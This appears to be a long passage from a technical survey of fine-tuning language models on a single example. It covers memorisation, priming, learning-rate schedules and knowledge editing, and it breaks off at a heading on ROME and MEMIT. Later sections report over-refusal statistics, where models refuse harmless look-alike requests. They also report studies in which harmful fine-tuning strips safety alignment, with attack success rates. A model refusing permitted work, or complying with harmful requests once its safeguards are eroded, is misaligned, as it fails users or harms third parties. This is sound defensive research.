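One natural explanation is that a more surprising word takes more learning. To reach a probability of one half, a word that starts at 0.1 needs its logit to rise by 2.2 if the other logits stay the same. A word that starts at 0.00001 needs a rise of 11.5, and this larger change would affect other prompts more. The first gradient step pushes the word's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's starting probability, so the push is nearly the same for both words (0.9 and 0.99999). The difference would have to build up over later steps.

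If that were the whole explanation, texts that the model memorised faster would also cause more priming. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five gradient steps. Memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, even though keyword probability predicted priming in all three. The link was also significantly different in FLAN, a fine-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM-2, so architecture alone can't explain why the models differ. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

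*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures entropy as well as probability. Low entropy means that the model is confident in its prediction. When training ignored tokens in the bottom 15% for both measurements, forgetting nearly disappeared. Surprising tokens therefore seem to be more harmful when the model is confident in a different word, as it often is when it needs correcting. Ignoring such tokens protects a model that is learning from thousands of examples, but in a one-example correction it could remove the right answer from the training.

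The words around the answer also matter. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models new facts about invented entities. After learning that a place called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, and random identifiers like it caused almost no forgetting even with a million new facts. "Greece" is presumably an unlikely answer in both cases, so its probability can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between internal representations, because a name that looks like a city's is represented similarly to real cities.

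Both findings fit Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the answer's probability affects the prediction error G and overlap affects the gradient kernel K. Overlap is unavoidable in a correction about a well-known country or office, because the question has to name that country or office.

### Putting the sentence in the prompt

Sun and colleagues also tested the smaller PaLM-2 by putting each of the 1,320 texts in the prompt instead of training on it. They told the model that the story was strange but true and that many strange consequences followed from it, then gave it the usual test prompts. Keyword probability predicted priming much less well than after training, although some relationship remained for a few keywords, such as "electrician". The weaker relationship is more striking because the wording encouraged the model to apply the story elsewhere.

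For an outdated fact, this is a reason to add a sentence like "Andy Burnham is now prime minister" to the prompt where practical. The weights stay the same, so nothing carries over to other conversations, but the prompt must include the sentence every time.

### Rewriting through intermediate ideas

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising it before training should reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this with what they call stepping stones:

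1. Find a text whose keyword is very unlikely.
2. Ask Gemini to rewrite it with the same facts, but to lead up to the keyword with explanations and a closely related word.
3. Train on the rewritten text instead of the original.
4. Test priming as before, and check memorisation on the original text.

One original text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first contrasts the colour with the usual yellow, then calls it "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". "Vermilion" is much less surprising after "red-orange". Suppose its probability was 0.00001 in the original. In the rewritten version, "red-orange" might have a probability of 0.001 and "vermilion" 0.1. The model still has to learn something unexpected, but no single word is as unexpected as "vermilion" was in the original.

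The researchers tried this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in total. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts. This is better evidence of causation than the correlation, because the keyword's probability changed while the facts stayed the same. Rewriting also changes things such as length and sentence structure, but a plain rewrite with the sentences shuffled reduced priming less, as did a text about the claim's consequences.

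To correct the prime minister's name, a maintainer could train on "Keir Starmer's successor, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, is Andy Burnham." The description makes the name easier to predict, but it also makes the training text less like users' questions, so the maintainer would need to check that the model now answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" correctly. A related method, *InfoSFT* (2026), changes the training loss instead of the text. It gives the most weight to tokens that the model predicts with moderate confidence, which improved the balance between learning and forgetting on mathematics, code and reasoning. It would give little weight to a very unlikely right answer unless someone first rewrote the text around it.

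### Discarding the largest updates

Sun and colleagues found their second remedy by accident. It leaves the text alone and undoes part of the training afterwards:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Train on the batches containing the Outlandish text, 20 in all.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the change in each weight.
4. Within each group of weights, return the 8% that changed most to their old values.
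5. Keep the other 92% of the changes.

The table compares the median reductions in priming for the two remedies.

| Model | Rewriting | Discarding the largest 8% |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The priming score fell by 96%. Memorisation stayed largely intact in all three models, and PaLM-2 was no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Discarding 4% instead of 8% reduced priming only mildly. The Gemma and Llama results come from only four of the 12 keywords.

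The result is surprising because researchers who prune updates normally keep the largest changes rather than discard them, assuming these contain most of what the model learned. Sun and colleagues had first tried keeping only the largest 15%, which preserved both memorisation and priming. Apparently, the model can recall the text with either the largest changes or the remaining ones alone, while priming depends mostly on the largest.

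Adam's update rule may help explain which changes these are. A weight whose gradient has the same sign in every batch moves by nearly the full learning rate at each step, which adds up to about 0.001 over 20 steps, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less. Since the Outlandish text is the only item that all 20 batches share, it probably causes many of the largest changes. This makes it plausible that the largest changes affect priming, but it doesn't explain why the model can recall the text without them.

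Pruning may discard too much. In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues trained a PaLM model on a false fact and then removed the largest 20% of the resulting changes, after which the model could no longer predict the keywords at all. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later paper measures memorisation as a probability ratio. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.1 scores 10,000 but may still not be the model's first choice. So a maintainer who prunes a correction should check the model's answer itself and then adjust the percentage.

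Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the pruning result. The closest later evidence comes from Palit and colleagues, who fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on many new facts. They then took the change in each weight matrix and subtracted its top singular direction, the single outer product of two vectors that best approximates the change. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. So the dominant part of the update caused much of the damage there too. But the removal also lowered recall of the new facts, and the researchers measured the loss of old answers rather than the spread of a new one to unrelated prompts.

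Kaplan and colleagues got better results by limiting changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. They briefly trained the model on facts it already knew and froze a copy. They then taught the model 8,000 new facts mixed with 8,000 known ones, penalising the KL divergence between its predictions and the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. Final accuracy on those facts was 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for LoRA, weight decay and penalties on moving the weights.

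## Learning-rate schedules and how long one example's effect lasts

A learning-rate schedule is a rule that changes the learning rate as training proceeds. Most long training runs begin with a warm-up, which raises the rate from near zero to a peak so that the first, erratic gradients don't throw the weights off course. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

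where t counts the steps since the peak and T is the number of steps from the peak to the end. Another common schedule, which *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes, holds the rate at its peak for a long stretch and then lowers it in a straight line to zero. A constant schedule never lowers it.

Long runs need the decay because every batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and smaller steps let them settle. With one training example there is nothing to average out. In the hand-worked linear classifier, each step multiplies the target's error by 1 − 5η, so a run with rates η₁, η₂, η₃ multiplies it by

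(1 − 5η₁)(1 − 5η₂)(1 − 5η₃).

The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, which for small rates depends almost entirely on the sum of the rates. Five steps at a constant 0.02 raise the target's score from −0.5 to 0.11. Five steps at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, which have the same sum, raise it to 0.12.

In a network, the order of the learning rates can matter because the gradient kernel changes during training, but it changes little over a correction of a few steps. So a correction usually uses a fixed learning rate, and the stopping rule determines how far the weights move.

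### Where to stop

Sinitsin and colleagues stopped training as soon as the wanted answer ranked first, Meng and colleagues trained until the loss fell to 0.03, and Jin and Ren took 30 steps on every mistake. Suppose again that "Starmer" has a logit of 5 and "Burnham" a logit of 3.

| Stopping rule | Final probability of "Burnham" | Change in the gap between the logits |
|---|---|---|
| "Burnham" ranks first | just over 0.50 | 2.0 |
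| Loss of 0.03 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| Loss of 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.6 |
| 30 steps | depends on the learning rate | depends on the learning rate |

With a fixed number of steps, the learning rate determines whether the correction works. In the linear classifier, 30 steps at a rate of 0.01 bring the target's score to 0.68, but 30 steps at 0.001 leave it at −0.29, still on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A loop that stops once the score crosses the boundary would succeed at either rate, after 8 steps at 0.01 or 81 at 0.001.

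Stopping at the boundary changes the model least but leaves the new answer barely ahead. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* on locate-then-edit methods, which use gradient descent to find a new output for one layer and then solve for weights that produce it. They stopped the descent once the new answer was the most probable, both for the plain question and with random text in front of it. With AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, this lowered the average probability of an edited fact in Llama-3-8B from 0.75 to 0.33. The unedited model assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it already answered correctly.

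After 10,000 edits, the early-stopped version scored 88.4 for recalling the edited facts, compared with 72.7 for the usual version. It also scored slightly higher on neighbouring facts. Each fix had a smaller margin, but later fixes disturbed it less. This is a reason to stop early mainly when more corrections will follow.

Training well past the boundary may also spread the new answer to other questions. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports that ROME edits to GPT-J raised the new answer's average probability from 0.27% to 41% on related questions where that answer was implausible. For example, after an edit changing who founded Microsoft, the model might give the new founder's name when asked which college the founder attended.

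### One large step or many small ones

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, analysed fine-tuning in which every step uses the whole training set. Large datasets make this impractical, but it is exactly what happens when the training set is one example. If g is the gradient at the starting weights, one step changes the weights by −ηg. Two steps change them by approximately

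−2ηg + η²Hg,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. One step at twice the rate would change them by −2ηg, so the two routes differ by η²Hg.

In the linear classifier, Hg is 5g, so the extra term only shortens the move. In a network, Hg can point in a different direction from g, which is why one large step and many small ones had different side effects in the network with a single hidden unit.

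It is uncertain how far the gradient's direction turns in practice. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image models on seven datasets and found that the gradients from the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first gradient, which means they were within about 37 degrees of it. Those gradients average over a whole dataset, and the gradient from one example may turn faster.

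In an online forum discussion, a commenter ran a quick experiment that is closer to a single-example correction because they trained on the same batch for several steps. They trained LoRA weights on a small Qwen 2.5 model and compared them by cosine similarity. The similarities were high for vectors with thousands of entries, but lower than the commenter had expected. The commenter suggested, with low confidence, that the gradient from a single example or step may be too noisy for one large step to replace several small ones. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model and one dataset, and the experiment didn't measure collateral change.

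A maintainer who finds a correction too strong might also scale down the finished weight change instead of retraining at a lower rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) proves that the two methods are not equivalent. Halving the change halves the Hg term, while halving the rate reduces it to a quarter. In the linear classifier, two steps at a rate of 0.1 change the weights by −0.15g. Halving that change gives −0.075g, whereas two steps at 0.05 give −0.0875g.

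It is still an open question whether small steps do less damage than one large step when both reach the same final probability, and a direct test on single factual corrections is hard to find.

### A loss that fell after one pass

Howard and Whitaker's *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023) describes an odd loss curve from fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions for three passes over the data. The loss stayed fairly flat within the second and third passes but dropped suddenly at the start of each, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to under 0.2. The model seemed to have learned from questions that it had seen only once.

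They first suspected a bug in the training library they used, since the other people who reported the pattern used it too. But someone found the same drops with his own training program, and others found them with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, which left memorisation as the remaining explanation.

To test whether the model was memorising questions, Howard and Whitaker trained it for two passes with the questions in the same order. In each pass, the learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If the model was memorising, it should have learned least from the questions it saw at a low rate. On the second pass, the loss did fall slowly at first, then dropped steeply when training reached the questions that the model had first seen at a high rate, and rose again near the end. The second pass's learning rate might have caused this pattern directly,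 but the loss did not rise at the end of the first pass, which had the same schedule.

In a companion piece with the same title, Whitaker reproduced the sudden drops with Llama-2-7B and 5,000 programming examples. They appeared when the model made three passes over those examples, but not when it made one pass over 15,000 different examples. With eight examples per step, a pass takes 625 steps, so the effect of one exposure was still visible hundreds of steps later.

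*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated data began to harm a model sooner when the learning rate decayed earlier, possibly because the model fits repeated examples more closely at low rates. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one exposure at a low rate teaches little but many exposures can add up to a close fit. A slow correction involves this kind of repetition, since every step trains on the same example.

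### The learning rate after the example

A high learning rate when the model sees an example strengthens that example's effect, and a high rate afterwards helps to erase it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found both patterns in Pythia, a family of open language models. Batches from the high-rate part of training had a stronger immediate effect, but by the end of the first pass through the data, the model had retained the most recent batches best.

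A learning-rate schedule can make an example's effect look more durable than it is. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents once each at different points in OLMo 2's training. At the end of training, documents from early and late in the run were about equally detectable, even though the early ones had kept at most 21% of their peak effect and the late ones at most 82%. The early documents had started from a higher peak because the model was trained on them at a higher learning rate.

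The number of training steps after an example is a poor measure of how much later training can erase its effect. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained language models to recall which web page answers a query, found that forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rates used after the model saw an example. Examples followed by 5,900 steps at very low learning rates were remembered as well as examples seen later in training.

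Part of this loss is simple shrinkage. AdamW, a version of Adam common in language-model training, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is a constant called the weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the resulting formula for the share of the final weights that comes from the update at step i:

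cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ).

A high learning rate at the time of an update increases the first factor, and high rates later reduce the others. Bergsma and colleagues found that this formula alone overestimates the influence of early updates, because weights that fit an early batch stop fitting it as the rest of the model changes.

A maintainer who can mix a correction into a longer training run should therefore place it late, but not at the very end if the learning rate decays to almost nothing. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' tests, the rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and specialised data helped most when placed just before the drop. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) likewise found that models make poor use of data they see when the learning rate is very low. If the rate is constant, the end is a better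 place for the correction, because models trained that way fit the last data they see especially closely, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025).

### One passage in 2.5 billion tokens

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single example directly. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch, using eight random seeds and four conditions. Copies with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in that step's batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, one was about an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and one was random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row.

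To isolate the effect of a passage, the experiment compared models that had seen it with models that had seen the other Beatles passage in the same place.

| Passage | Advantage after 50 steps | Advantage at the end | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 nats | 0.010 nats (p = 0.25) | 0.025 nats |
| Real drummer | 0.044 nats | −0.009 nats (p = 0.71) | 0.079 nats |

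Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An advantage of 0.04 nats per token means that the model gave each token of the passage about 4% more probability, on average. The advantage appeared in all eight seeds after 50 steps, and at the end neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Only the result for the pianist is good evidence of forgetting, because the final test would probably have missed the effect for the drummer even if none of it had faded.

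Weight decay alone can't explain the loss of the pianist's advantage. The learning rates after step 200 add up to about 3.1, so with a weight decay of 0.1, by the formula, about 73% of the original update remains. If the advantage had shrunk in proportion, it would still have been about 0.029 nats, which the test would detect most of the time. The later examples must have overwritten much of that advantage.

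Although the passage's effect on predictions faded, the weights kept moving away from those of the model that never received it. The distance between the two sets of weights was 1.4 fifty steps after the insertion and about 235 by the end, which is 44.1% of the average distance between models with different seeds. This distance does not measure how differently the models behave.

The loss barrier is a better guide to that. To calculate it, Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two finished models A and B in 21 different proportions and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text:

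barrier = max over α of [ L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B) ].

Here α is the share of model B in the mixture. A low barrier means that the models lie in the same broad valley of the loss. The barrier between a model with an inserted row and its twin averaged 0.15, which is 3.0% of the 4.93 average between models with different seeds. So the inserted row moved the model to a different point in the same valley.

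A tiny change early in training slightly alters every later gradient, and these differences accumulate in directions that hardly affect the loss. The example's content made almost no difference, since random characters moved the weights about as far as either story did. The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because models with different seeds can arrange similar internal units in different orders, which inflates the distance between the models. Still, a large and lasting weight change is not evidence that the model retains the example.

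This experiment is weaker evidence about corrections than it might appear. The model was small, with 98% of its training still to come, and the passage appeared in one step alongside 255 other rows. A correction instead trains a finished model on the target alone until the answer changes. Speck and Shepard also measured the probability of the passage, not whether the model could answer a question about it.

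### Whether a fix survives further training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed one CounterFact answer at a time by fine-tuning a single layer at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, stopping at a loss of 0.01 or after 25 steps. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, from which they had removed any text that shared keywords with the edited fact.

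In Llama-3-8B, 63% of the fine-tuned fixes survived a round of instruction training, in which the model learns from questions and answers. By comparison, 37% of ROME's fixes survived, and 82% of those made by MALMEN, a trained editor similar to MEND. Facts the model knew before the edit were much more stable. It lost about a fifth of them during the edit, but hardly any more during the later training.

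In GPT-2 XL, older facts lasted better than corrections made with ROME, even though the model gave the corrections a probability above 99% and the older facts only about 60%. Wen and Zhang suggest that this is because the model had learned the older facts from many different sentences, but each correction from one sentence, in one layer. If so, training on several rephrasings of a correction may protect it better than lowering the loss further.

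Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, studied 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. None of the editing methods was fine-tuning. Most combinations lost some edits, but the losses varied widely. After 100 MEMIT edits on ZsRE, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 86% to 23% in Llama-2, but only from 99% to 98% in GPT-J.

The two papers disagree about whether freezing the edited layer helps. Wen and Zhang found that it helped in GPT-2 XL, where training only the last few layers preserved fixes as well as older facts. In Llama-2, Cheng and colleagues found that 98% of 100 AlphaEdit edits still worked after training all the layers, but only 72% after training just the unedited ones. They think training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. The models and editing methods also differed, so a maintainer would have to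 test freezing on the model in question. Adding the corrected example to the later training data is simpler and works whichever layers are trained.

When a model loses a fix, it doesn't usually return to its old answer. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL answer, with a probability of 99%, that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. After two passes over unrelated web text, the model's top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Microsoft, the original and correct answer, was not among them. A model that loses its correction about the prime minister might therefore name neither Burnham nor Starmer, and a test that only checks for "Starmer" would miss the failure.

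## One example meant to change behaviour widely

Sometimes a maintainer wants one example to change answers to much more than rephrasings of it. If a model explains how to get past a security check, training it to refuse that one question is of little use unless it also refuses to write malware or help with fraud. Those changes count as collateral because the requests aren't rephrasings of the target, but here they are the purpose of the update. They are a problem only when the model also starts refusing requests it should still answer.

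### Repairing a model with one refusal

Safety alignment trains chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged five models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each open model on one refusal, which paired the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." They made ten passes over this example, each a single gradient step, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

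The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

| Model | Before the damage | After the damage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

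The repair hardly affected other abilities. When the researchers mixed the harmful examples with school mathematics problems, the repair left Llama-3.1's accuracy on those problems unchanged at 84.7% and lowered Mistral's and Qwen's by 0.1 points each. Heavier damage was no harder to undo. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the same refusal lowered the attack success rate from 99.4% to zero in Llama-3.1, and from 100% to 17.0% in Mistral and 10.6% in Qwen. The refusal worked even when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

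Zhang and colleagues searched 256 refusals for one that would make the model's predictions resemble the undamaged model's on harmful requests while keeping them close to the fine-tuned model's on its ordinary task. The search needs a copy of the undamaged model, but choosing a sensible example by hand might work nearly as well. In Llama-2, three refusals of very general questions, such as "How can I cause damage?", each left an attack success rate of 0.3% or less. A refusal about illegal activity left 0.6%, one about personal financial advice 15.2%, and one about malware 16.4%, so even the least effective of these undid most of the damage.

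### Did the models learn to refuse or recover it?

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the structure of the gradient. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size. For refusals, the 20 largest terms made up 86% to 95% of the gradient's total squared size in the four open models. The main directions of a single general refusal's gradient also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over the whole set, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. The researchers conclude that different refusals push the weights in almost the same direction, nearly opposite to the push from harmful training.

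The small number of large outer products explains less than it seems to, because any short example produces only a few, one per token, whatever its subject. The overlap between refusals is better evidence, though some of it may come from their wording. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, point out that refusals tend to be highly repetitive. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, the number of steps needed to learn the one example doesn't grow with the number of weights. The proof doesn't show how far the effect spreads.

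A simpler explanation is that the models had never lost the ability to refuse, and the harmful examples may only have suppressed it. The results for Mistral and Qwen fit this well, since each ended a little below its own starting level. Mistral also still answered more harmful requests than Qwen, as it had before the damage. If the example had taught both models to refuse from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for that difference to remain.

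Another hint comes from a repair example that wasn't really a refusal. The researchers searched a different collection and selected the request "Tell me something bad" with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for." This example also brought both Llama models' scores to zero. That could mean even this weak example was enough to bring the old refusals back, but a model that claimed not to understand any harmful request would also score zero.

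The decisive test would be to take a model that had never learned to refuse and train it on the same single example. The nearest comparison is *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which trained base models on 1,000 refusals mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, to about 75%. Fewer refusals might have been enough, so this only suggests that learning to refuse takes more data than recovering that behaviour after it is lost.

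### Plain statements tested on natural text

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on simple examples could change a model's behaviour in more complicated text. A canonical example is a plain instance of good or bad behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The model trains on one example per behaviour. In the capitals set, the test is a natural paragraph that leads up to the capital without using the training sentence. Other sets cover company bosses, recent events, stereotypes, the balance between "he" and "she" after job titles, and verb agreement. Each set has between 20 and 1,000 behaviours, and the model trains on all of them together rather than separately.

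Natural text often has several reasonable continuations, so the right answer doesn't have to rank first. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the right capital a probability of at least 20%, or the right chief executive's name at least 5%. For stereotypes, the model must give the stereotyped word a probability of at most 0.1%.

The rules also limit how much the model may deteriorate. If L is its average loss on general web text before training and L′ the loss afterwards, then

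L′ / L ≤ 1 + ε,

where ε is 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. For a model with a loss of 3, the strictest limit allows a rise of just 0.00003.

An average over web text can miss damage on texts similar to the example, so Hewitt and colleagues added hard negatives, which are texts where the new answer would be plausible but wrong. One describes Japan's well-preserved temples and leads up to "Kyoto". A model that has learned to say "Tokyo" whenever Japan comes up will do worse on it. Hard negatives serve the same purpose as CounterFact's neighbouring organisations.

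### Sense fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning struggled under these limits, so Hewitt and colleagues tried a model whose structure makes spread easier to control. The Backpack, a language model with 170 million weights, stores several "sense vectors" for every token, 804,112 in all. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of the tokens so far, giving each vector c a weight α that depends on the context:

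h = Σ α_c c.

The logit of token y is then the inner product e_y · h, where e_y is that token's output vector.

Sense fine-tuning trains about ten of these vectors per example and freezes nearly everything else. It selects the vectors that have large weights on the example but small weights in ordinary text. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", it picks vectors belonging to "aur", a piece of the word "Nauru". For an answer of one token, a gradient step changes a selected vector to

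c + ηα_c (e_a − ē),

where e_a is the output vector of the wanted answer and ē is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

This makes it easy to calculate how much the change affects other text. Suppose training changes one vector, which has a weight of 0.4 on the example and 0.1 in a paragraph about Nauru's economy. Every logit in the paragraph changes by a quarter as much as it does on the example. As in the linear classifier, this ratio is exact at any learning rate, because the logits are linear in the trained vector and the weights α stay fixed. Text that doesn't contain the piece "aur" is unaffected.

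The table shows the average gain in success over the six sets, in percentage points. The Backpack started at 29.6%.

| Largest allowed rise in loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Most of the gain at the strictest limit came from pronouns (12.0 points) and verb agreement (10.6 points). Success on capitals rose only from 9.9% to 12.5%, and success on recent events rose by only 0.2 points. Pronouns and verb forms may be easier because the model only has to shift probability between two words that are already plausible, whereas a rarely mentioned capital may start with almost no probability.

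Sense fine-tuning did worse than the other methods on the hard negatives, except at the strictest limit, where it did almost no damage. The formula would predict this, because a trained vector for "Japan" raises the logit of "Tokyo" wherever the model uses that vector, including in the paragraph about Kyoto.

The method also helped GPT-J, which is 35 times larger than the Backpack and has no sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues added the change in the Backpack's log-probabilities to GPT-J's predictions. Under the strictest limit on how much else could change, this raised average success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA on GPT-J itself and nothing for full fine-tuning. Under the loosest limit, full fine-tuning did better, with a gain of 11.5 points compared with 8.3 for the Backpack method.

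### Refusals that reach harmless requests

The safety repair also needs to be tested on hard negatives, which here are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on database queries, mathematics, summaries and general questions, but hardly any of these resemble a harmful request. A repaired model could pass all these tests and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a running program. Researchers call this over-refusal. After the repair, Llama-3.1 refused slightly more harmful requests than it had before the damage, so it may have become stricter about harmless ones as well.

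Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how over-refusal declines as prompts get further from the training prompts. They fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, to refuse a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o then rewrote those requests as harmless ones, for example changing a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening it legally. Further rewrites moved progressively away from the original.

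| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training on refusals alone | Refused after training on refusals and ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Free to drop any details | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Ordinary examples limited the spread of refusals, especially to distant requests, but the model still refused most of the closely related ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces the problem to the gradient kernel, which stayed large between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout training. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

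To reduce the overlap, they first trained the model to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently, then taught it to refuse. This raised the share of look-alikes that the smallest model answered from 73% to 98% on a test that had also supplied prompts for the first stage. On four other tests, the share rose by 10 or 11 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues tested the gradient explanation more directly. For a harmless look-alike, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. Let g_r and g_h be the loss gradients for those two answers, and let ḡ be the average gradient from training on refusals of harmful prompts. A small step along −ḡ changes m by approximately

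η (g_r − g_h) · ḡ.

The look-alike therefore moves toward refusal if its refusal gradient overlaps more with ḡ than its helpful gradient does. A somewhat stricter condition, which guarantees this movement for small steps, held for 70% to 84% of look-alikes in three models. But the predicted and measured changes were only weakly correlated (0.24 to 0.37). Overlap seems to be a cause of over-refusal, but it leaves much of the variation between prompts unexplained. Chen and colleagues don't present it as the only cause.

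### What decides how far one example reaches

These over-refusal studies used many refusals, so they probably exaggerate the side effects of training on one. In the closest experiment to training on a single refusal, Zhang and colleagues added the main directions of that refusal's gradient to a damaged model's weights and varied the size of the change. With a multiplier below about 0.8, the model still answered many harmful requests. Above 1.2, it refused so many harmless ones that its performance on ordinary tasks fell rapidly. The update that restored safety was therefore not much smaller than one that caused over-refusal, so a maintainer would have to test both harmful and harmless requests to find the right size.

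The model's existing abilities may matter even more. Fine-tuning on one refusal changed the answers to nearly all harmful requests in the Llama models, whereas fine-tuning on one plain sentence per country raised success on capitals by no more than 11.2 points in the Backpack and GPT-J, even at the loosest limit on damage. These limits bias the comparison against the sentences about capitals, but a behaviour a model already has probably still spreads much more easily than a fact it has to learn.

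Which requests the model answers differently after fine-tuning depends on what they share with the example. This favours a general question for a broad safety repair, since a refusal about malware may share less with requests about fraud or violence. But a harmless request can share nearly everything with a harmful one. Changing the learning rate or the wording won't reliably separate the two, so the maintainer needs examples of requests the model should still answer.

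Xue and colleagues found that 248 harmless versions of the training requests reduced refusals of harmless requests much more than about 22,000 ordinary examples did. After safety training, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems with the ordinary examples and 1.0% with the harmless versions. On a difficult set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, but the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

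## ROME and MEMIT compute the weight change directly

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) first use gradient descent to find a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. They then solve an equation for a weight change that produces this output while changing the layer's output for other inputs as little as possible. Fine-tuning also uses gradient descent, but applies it directly to the weights.

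### A layer as a table of keys and values

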